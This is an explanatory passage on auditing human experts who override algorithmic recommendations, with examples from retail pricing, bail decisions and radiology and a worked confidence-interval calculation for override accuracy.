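A second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group. This reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. Blocking overrides that the company expected to perform well lowered profit. Blocking those it expected to perform poorly again seemed to help, but this time the result was not statistically significant.

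This evidence is unusually good because it comes from random assignment in a working business and measures profit. It supports selecting overrides rather than banning them. However, a company's predictions may miss the same things the algorithm misses. If neither includes information about a new trend, a manager's best override could look like a bad one. Letting a small random share of blocked overrides go ahead would show whether this was happening.

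### Auditing an override log

An institution could allow only people with a good record to override the system, instead of judging each override. The bail study gives some support for this, since an estimated 10% of judges beat the risk score and their performance persisted. But the study did not change who could override, so the policy is untested. It would also work only if the institution could identify the right people.

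On a task with two possible answers, the basic audit is simple. For each override, someone records the system's recommendation, the expert's decision and the eventual outcome, then counts how often the expert was right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the break-even point is one half. Otherwise, each direction of override needs its own count and threshold. An approximate 95% interval shows how far chance could have affected the result:

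interval = share right ± 1.96 × √(share right × share wrong ÷ number of overrides)

Suppose that an expert was right in 26 of 60 overrides, or 43%. Her overrides produced eight more errors than accepting the system's recommendations would have. But the confidence interval runs from about 31% to 56%, which includes 50%, so we can't conclude from the audit that her overrides do harm in the long run. If she had been right in 86 of 200, also 43%, the interval would be about 36% to 50%, with the upper end just below one half, which would barely count as reasonable evidence of harm.

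Collecting enough overrides can take a long time. An expert who makes five overrides a month needs more than three years to reach 200, and by then the system may have changed. Testing many people also produces false accusations. If a hospital audits 100 experts whose overrides are truly right half the time, two or three will probably have intervals entirely below 50% by chance. Checking the result in a later period, or starting with a second opinion instead of a ban, would reduce the damage from these mistakes.

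The expert under audit must not determine the outcomes used to judge her overrides. Suppose a radiologist dismisses an AI's finding of cancer, orders no further tests and records the patient as healthy. If the audit relies on that record, it will count her override as right whether or not the patient has cancer. Later diagnoses, biopsies or a panel that sees neither her decision nor the AI's would provide a better check. A bail judge's decision to detain someone is harder to check, because no record can show what the person would have done if released.

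An override log also omits the AI errors that an expert accepted. A reader who agrees with every recommendation will have an empty log, even if she misses most of the cancers the AI misses. The audit therefore needs a random sample of accepted recommendations as well, with outcomes established in the same way. Together, the two sets of cases give the expert's catch rate and false-override rate, and show whether she should accept more advice, accept less, or choose her overrides differently.
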